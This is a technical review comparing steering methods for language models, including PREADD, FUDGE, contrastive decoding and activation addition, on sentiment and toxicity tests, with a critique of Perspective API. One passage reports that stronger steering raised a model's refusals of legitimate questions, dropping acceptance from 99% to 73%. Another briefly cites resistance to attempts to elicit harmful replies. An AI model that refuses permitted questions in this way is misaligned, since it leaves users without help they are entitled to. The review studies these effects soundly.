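| Method | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Perplexity (positive to negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.168 | 0.141 | 51.3 |
| Ordinary prompting | 0.307 | 0.365 | 53.5 |
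| FUDGE | 0.532 | 0.551 | 25.1 |
| PREADD | 0.631 | 0.624 | 68.4 |

PREADD changed the sentiment most often, but its text was somewhat less fluent. FUDGE's low perplexity can't be fairly compared with that of the other methods, because FUDGE sampled from the 100 most probable tokens and the others sampled from the whole vocabulary.

The size of PREADD's lead over prompting is uncertain. At α = 1 PREADD is ordinary prompting, and Pei and colleagues used the same prefixes for both, yet the α = 1 run scored 0.412 and the prompting baseline scored 0.307. With 1,000 prompts, that gap is about five standard errors, too large to be due to chance, and they do not explain it. Doubling the prefix's effect gained 32 percentage points over the baseline but 22 over the α = 1 run. PREADD's margin over FUDGE may also be overstated, because the trials of different strengths used the same prompts as the main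 test.

### Methods built on the same contrast

Several other methods also steer with the difference between two sets of probabilities, but they get the two sets from different places.

**Self-debiasing**, by Schick and colleagues, is the closest forerunner of PREADD. It also runs one model with and without a request for bad text, but it subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms and never boosts a token. If the request raises a token's probability by x, the method multiplies the original probability by e^(−λx), where λ sets the strength. With λ = 10, the three tokens in the example get about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. The stray token gains almost nothing, so the method avoids PREADD's fault. But it is weak against rare offensive words. A word whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05 with the request keeps 61% of its weight, compared with 2% under PREADD at α = −1.

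*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes two models, an "expert" on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. After truncating the base model's list of candidate tokens, it adds the difference between the two models' logits to the base model's. The paper also tests the anti-expert alone against the base model, which is PREADD's formula at α = −2 with a toxic model in place of a toxic prefix. The base model, GPT-2 Large, produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts. The anti-expert alone cut this to 19% but raised perplexity from 25 to 52. The matched pair cut it to 13%, with a perplexity of 32. This is good evidence for contrasting two closely matched alternatives, as Yang and colleagues advise.

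*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) picks, from the plausible tokens, those whose probability under a stronger model is highest relative to their probability under a weaker one. It aims to improve text in general rather than control a particular attribute.

**Classifier-free guidance**, as Sanchez and colleagues use it, applies PREADD's formula with γ in place of α. The prefix is the user's own prompt, and the formula compares the model's predictions with and without it. Values of γ above 1 make the model follow the prompt more closely. The best value depends on the task. For a 2-billion-parameter coding model, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 19.5% at γ = 1 to 20.9% at 1.5, then fell to 16.5% at 2. When people judged how well a chatbot followed its instructions, γ = 3 did best.

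### Moving the contrast into training data

In RLCD, Yang and Klein, with researchers at Meta and UCLA, used contrasting prompts to make training data. The model answers each question twice, for example once with a prompt for harmless replies and once with a prompt for harmful ones. RLCD labels the first answer as better without checking it. A preference model learns from these pairs, and reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the original model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. The finished model needs only one run per token, but the strength of the steering can no longer be adjusted.

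Human raters compared RLCD with RLAIF, in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt and then judges which is better. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, RLCD scored clearly higher on harmlessness, 5.62 to 3.38 on a scale where 4.5 is a tie. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the margin shrank to 4.71 against 4.29. At the smaller size, fine-tuning on the good answers did about as well as RLCD on harmlessness (4.49 against 4.51) but much worse on helpfulness.

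The prompt does not guarantee that the first answer is better. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) therefore adds a step in which the model scores each pair, again using contrasting prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest using PREADD to adjust how much the two answers differ.

### Contrasting prompts in 2026

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast to models already trained to follow instructions. It compares a custom system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation, with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". Ordinary prompting has strength 0 on its scale but α = 1 in PREADD, so a strength of 1 corresponds to α = 2.

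At that setting, all five models they tested followed formatting and length instructions more accurately, by 1 to 9 percentage points. At PREADD's α = 3, four of the five did worse than with ordinary prompting. The gains were larger when the instruction went against the model's training. When told to imitate a weak student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still solved 91% of maths problems under ordinary prompting, but only 31.5% at α = 2 and 11% at α = 3.

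Stronger control also had side effects. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to answer only questions in one field, raising α to 2 increased its refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 18% to 61%, but reduced its acceptance of legitimate questions from 99% to 73%. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance as stable, despite this drop in their own results.

Bi and colleagues report large safety gains from opposing prompts. Llama 2 7B Chat resisted 97% of attempts to elicit harmful replies, up from 41%, and a Mistral model resisted 39%, up from 10%. However, they didn't test the safe prompt alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the contrast. They did test single prompts when measuring whether models follow a supplied document over their own memory. There, contrasting the prompts often scored only a few points higher than using the better prompt alone.

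*DoubtLess* (2026) uses the idea to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It runs a second model under a "brief" and a "verbose" prompt and adds the difference between the two outputs to the main model's logits. This lowers the logits of tokens that start another round of checking. The method considers only tokens in the main model's nucleus, which guards against stray tokens. It leaves the logit of the marker that ends the reasoning unchanged, and it stops steering when the answer begins.

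## How well the two methods reduce toxic output

Yang and Klein did not test FUDGE on toxicity in 2021. Its toxicity results come from later papers that compared new methods against their own versions of FUDGE as a baseline. The first was the PREADD paper.

Most of the tests use Perspective API to score text and RealToxicityPrompts as the source of prompts. Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. RealToxicityPrompts, which Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset as having 25,000 sentences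 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, each split into a prompt and a continuation.

### The PREADD test

Pei and colleagues used two sets of 1,000 prompts from this dataset, one chosen at random and one containing the most toxic prompts. OPT-6.7B wrote a 32-token continuation of each prompt, and Perspective scored the continuation alone. PREADD used α = −1. The "harmless request" in the table is PREADD's handwritten prefix with "not" added, used as an ordinary prompt.

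| Method | Toxicity, random prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Relevance, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.152 | 0.375 | 62.9 | 0.272 |
| Harmless request | 0.200 | 0.441 | 66.3 | 0.282 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 | 26.6 | 0.292 |
| PREADD, handwritten prefix | 0.134 | 0.299 | 69.1 | 0.253 |
| PREADD, retrieved prefix | 0.122 | 0.326 | 75.5 | 0.250 |

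Relevance is how similar the continuation is in meaning to the prompt, as scored by a separate model. On the toxic prompts, PREADD with the handwritten prefix lowered the average toxicity score by 20% and FUDGE lowered it by 5%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On the random prompts, neither version of PREADD differed significantly from FUDGE. Asking the model for harmless text made its output more toxic on both sets. With GPT-J-6B, the methods ranked the same on the toxic prompts, except that PREADD did better with the retrieved prefix (0.240) than with the handwritten one (0.269). FUDGE scored 0.293 and the base model scored 0.301.

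These scores leave out the prompt, which no steering method can change. When Perspective scored the prompt and continuation together, PREADD's handwritten prefix lowered the average score only from 0.757 to 0.742. PREADD stops the model from adding more abuse, sometimes by changing the subject. For example, one prompt curses a clothing shop and everyone who bought its ugly jacket. FUDGE's continuation swears at the buyers again, while PREADD's moves on to the jacket's resale price.

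### What human raters found

Paid raters labelled 400 continuations of toxic prompts from the base model and 400 from PREADD, but none from FUDGE. They judged 56.0% of the base model's continuations toxic and 43.8% of PREADD's. They called fewer of PREADD's continuations fluent (56.5% against 61.5%) and more of them relevant (60.0% against 55.5%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The raters' instructions defined toxicity in almost the same words as PREADD's prefix, which probably helped the method.

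An earlier, smaller evaluation was less favourable to PREADD. Raters compared 100 pairs of continuations and said which was better on each measure. They preferred PREADD on toxicity by 43 to 30, but the base model on fluency by 41 to 32 and on relevance by 42 to 31, with the rest tied. With so few pairs, all three gaps could be due to chance. Pei and colleagues set this design aside because it penalised continuations that were acceptable but slightly worse than their partner. That objection is reasonable, but direct comparison can also detect small losses of quality that yes-or-no labels miss.

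The larger evaluation also allows a rough comparison with redrafting. The base model needs about 2.3 drafts for each acceptable continuation and PREADD about 1.8, but a PREADD draft takes twice the computation, so 1.8 of them take as much as 3.6 ordinary drafts. Redrafting therefore uses less computation on average, though steering can help more on prompts where nearly every draft is toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had GPT-2 write ten drafts and kept the least toxic. This worked poorly on toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely wrote a non-toxic continuation.

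### Whether FUDGE had a fair test

As in the sentiment test, only FUDGE was limited to sampling from the 100 most likely tokens. Pei and colleagues did not run the base model with the same cut-off, so it is unclear how much of FUDGE's effect came from the predictor. The cut-off may have lowered toxicity by itself. It may instead have raised toxicity, since the most likely words after an abusive prompt are often abusive, in which case the predictor had a larger effect than the results suggest.

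FUDGE's predictor was also trained on the wrong kind of text. FUDGE is exact only if the predictor describes the base model's own continuations, but this predictor, a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, was trained on the labels in RealToxicityPrompts and so learned how web pages continue. However, those labels came from Perspective, which also scored the results, and that should have favoured FUDGE.

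FUDGE's plain multiplication is also a milder intervention than PREADD at α = −1, and Pei and colleagues report no search over FUDGE's strength, though they tuned its predictor's learning rate. The difference in strength probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because PREADD still scored 0.329 at α = −0.5. The test is good evidence that PREADD beats a quickly built FUDGE on very toxic prompts, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with a FUDGE whose predictor learned from the base model's own output.

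### An independent test

Dekoninck and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared the methods on a different task. They took 2,000 toxic messages from the politics board of the website 4chan and had three models write replies of up to 32 tokens. They scored the replies with Perspective and used the unsteered model to measure their perplexity.

| Method | Llama-2-13b toxicity | Llama-2-13b perplexity | Pythia-12b toxicity | MPT-7b toxicity |
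|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.288 | 13.5 | 0.264 | 0.269 |
| Self-debiasing | 0.251 | 15.5 | 0.230 | 0.253 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 | 14.7 | 0.212 | 0.241 |
| PREADD | 0.208 | 12.7 | 0.183 | 0.190 |
| Union | 0.201 | 11.1 | 0.170 | 0.193 |
| Union with classifier | 0.172 | 11.4 | 0.148 | 0.174 |

PREADD lowered toxicity by 28% to 31% and FUDGE by 10% to 20%. FUDGE did much better here than in the first test on toxic prompts, and the sampling was probably fairer. In this framework, the classifier scores only the most probable tokens, but the others stay available and receive the score of the text so far. The classifier again learned from other people's writing, a set of online comments published by Jigsaw.

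PREADD also ran at a higher strength than it appears to from the paper's formula. Dekoninck and colleagues write the formula as M − 0.6 M_toxic, where M stands for the base model's log-probabilities and M_toxic for those with the toxic prefix. Their framework divides all the weights by their sum, which is 0.4, so the real weights are 2.5 and −1.5, equivalent to PREADD at α = −1.5. FUDGE ran at its standard strength of 1. PREADD's fluency varied between models. On Pythia-12b its perplexity was 32.4, against 22.9 for the base model and 24.4 for FUDGE.

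On the smaller and older GPT-2 models, Dekoninck and colleagues reduced PREADD's strength to the equivalent of α = −1. FUDGE was then slightly ahead on the two smallest models (0.27 against 0.28, and 0.27 against 0.29), and PREADD was slightly ahead on the two largest. They attribute this to small models not understanding the prefix well enough. PREADD relies on the base model to recognise toxicity, so it steers weakly when that model is weak, whereas FUDGE's predictor doesn't depend on the base model's abilities.

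### The union operator

The last two rows of the table use Dekoninck and colleagues' own formula, which avoids PREADD's problem with stray tokens. For each token, their union operator takes the larger of the token's probabilities with and without the toxic prefix. Subtracting the union instead of M_toxic changes a token's weight only if the toxic prefix makes that token more likely.

With a weight of 0.96 on the union, the weights again have to be divided by their sum, which is now 0.04. The rule for each token is then:

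- If the prefix does not raise the token's probability, the weight is P(next | text), as in the base model.
- If the prefix multiplies the probability by r, the weight is P(next | text) / r²⁴.

In the earlier "My neighbour is" example, the prefix doubles the probability of "scum", so the formula divides its weight by about 17 million. "A" and "kind" keep their original weights and end up at about 62% and 38%. The stray scrap of code, which PREADD would draw about 6% of the time, stays near 0.1%. But such a steep penalty also suppresses harmless words. A word that becomes only 10% more likely after the prefix, for whatever reason, loses nine-tenths of its weight.

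Dividing by the sum turns the classifier's weight of 0.04 in the last row into 1, which is FUDGE's standard strength. The best method in the test is therefore FUDGE combined with a one-sided version of PREADD. Adding the classifier lowered toxicity on all three models beyond what the union achieved alone, so the trained predictor and the prompt seem to catch partly different kinds of toxic text. With a weight of 0.99 on the union, the combination reached a toxicity score of 0.162 on Llama-2-13b.

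The gain looks smaller when GPT-4 judges the replies instead of Perspective. Dekoninck and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the better reply based on both toxicity and relevance. On Llama-2-13b, it chose the combination at the 0.96 setting in 43% of cases and PREADD in 35%. When the union without the classifier was compared with PREADD, GPT-4 chose the union in 40% of cases and PREADD in 38%.

### Activation steering and newer methods

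In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tested activation addition, a form of activation steering. It brought OPT's toxicity score to 0.112 on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They compared this with the 0.122 that Pei and colleagues had reported for PREADD with a retrieved prefix, and concluded that activation addition's output was 8% less toxic.

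The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two groups sampled text differently. Turner and colleagues drew only from the top 30% of the probability at each step and penalised repeated words. With those settings, their unsteered OPT scored 0.134, whereas the unsteered OPT in the PREADD test scored 0.152. Each method should be measured against its own baseline:

| Method | Unsteered | Steered | Reduction |
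|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 0.134 | 0.112 | 16% |
| FUDGE | 0.152 | 0.128 | 16% |
| PREADD, handwritten prefix | 0.152 | 0.134 | 12% |
| PREADD, retrieved prefix | 0.152 | 0.122 | 20% |

On this measure, activation addition does about as well as the other two methods. Turner and colleagues did not use the most toxic prompts, where PREADD had its clearest advantage. Their table of results also contains two copying errors. It lists FUDGE's base model as GPT-2 Medium instead of OPT-6.7B, and it gives the relevance of PREADD with a retrieved prefix as 0.326 instead of 0.284. The 0.326 figure is that method's toxicity score on toxic prompts.

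More recent work doesn't settle which approach is best. In 2026, An and colleagues tested whether their method, which adds a bonus to characteristic words, could produce toxic or non-toxic text as requested. It did so 78% of the time, compared with 77% for DExperts, 53% for GeDi and 50% for prompting. The prompted model almost never wrote toxic text even when told to, which lowered its score here but would be welcome in most applications. An and colleagues did not test FUDGE, PREADD or activation steering.

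A method closer to FUDGE compared well with activation steering, though on behaviours other than toxicity. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had a model write several candidates for its next sentence and kept the one that a small predictor rated best. The predictor uses the model's internal states to estimate whether the finished response will, for example, refuse a request or flatter the user. On two of three models, this method preserved output quality better than activation steering did. On the third, it worked on two datasets where activation steering failed and did about as well on the other four.

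Kortukov and colleagues also found that a predictor trained only on final answers was poor at predicting behaviour from unfinished reasoning. This supports FUDGE's central idea of training on partial texts. Unlike FUDGE, their method needs access to the model's internal states.

The choice of base model can matter as much as steering. Turner and colleagues measured a toxicity score of 0.114 for unsteered Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, almost the same as for their steered OPT. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Cohere, rescored Stanford's widely used HELM benchmark and found that about 2% of continuations were toxic for two of Cohere's models and 10% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002. These comparisons include no unsteered score for a model newer than Llama 3, so they don't show how much toxicity is left for FUDGE or PREADD to remove from 2026 models.

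### What the toxicity score misses

A lower toxicity score can mean that the model has become worse at writing about minority groups or in the language they use. Xu and colleagues applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 Medium and measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity rises when a model gets worse at predicting text. With PPLM, it roughly doubled on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, but rose 4.3-fold on tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

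The harm grew as the control got stronger. Before steering, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Human raters also found that the steered models wrote worse continuations for prompts in African-American English and strayed from the topic more often.

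Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues did not test FUDGE or PREADD. FUDGE's predictors in the two toxicity tests learned from the same kind of labels, so they probably have the same fault. PREADD uses no labels unless it retrieves its prefixes, but its base model may associate a dialect with toxic text. Xu and colleagues expect prompting methods to show similar biases.

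Perspective is poorly suited to detecting this harm because it has the same bias. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, review evidence that it too often flags African-American English and slurs that minority groups have reclaimed, while missing hatred expressed without obvious keywords. A method can therefore get a better score by steering away from a dialect. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that the score does not measure severity or how many people would object. A fall in the average from 0.375 to 0.299 is therefore hard to interpret by itself, so the human ratings are stronger evidence.

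### Scores that nobody can reproduce

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without announcing every change, so the same text could get different scores in different years. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the average score of the dataset's own continuations fell from 0.38 to 0.28. This 0.10 drop is larger than the 0.076 by which PREADD improved on the base model for toxic prompts.

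Comparisons within one paper are fairly safe if the researchers scored all the outputs together. Comparisons that copy scores from an earlier paper, as Turner and colleagues did, may partly reflect changes in Perspective. Pei and colleagues also appear to have used the published labels. If so, they trained FUDGE's predictor on a 2020 standard of toxicity but scored FUDGE's output with a later version of Perspective.

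Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and the company will not help users move to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun these tests with the same scorer or score a new method on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these don't cover newly written continuations.

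For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or fixed versions of open-weight classifiers whose scores researchers have checked against real judgements. Changing the classifier doesn't necessarily remove the old biases. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.
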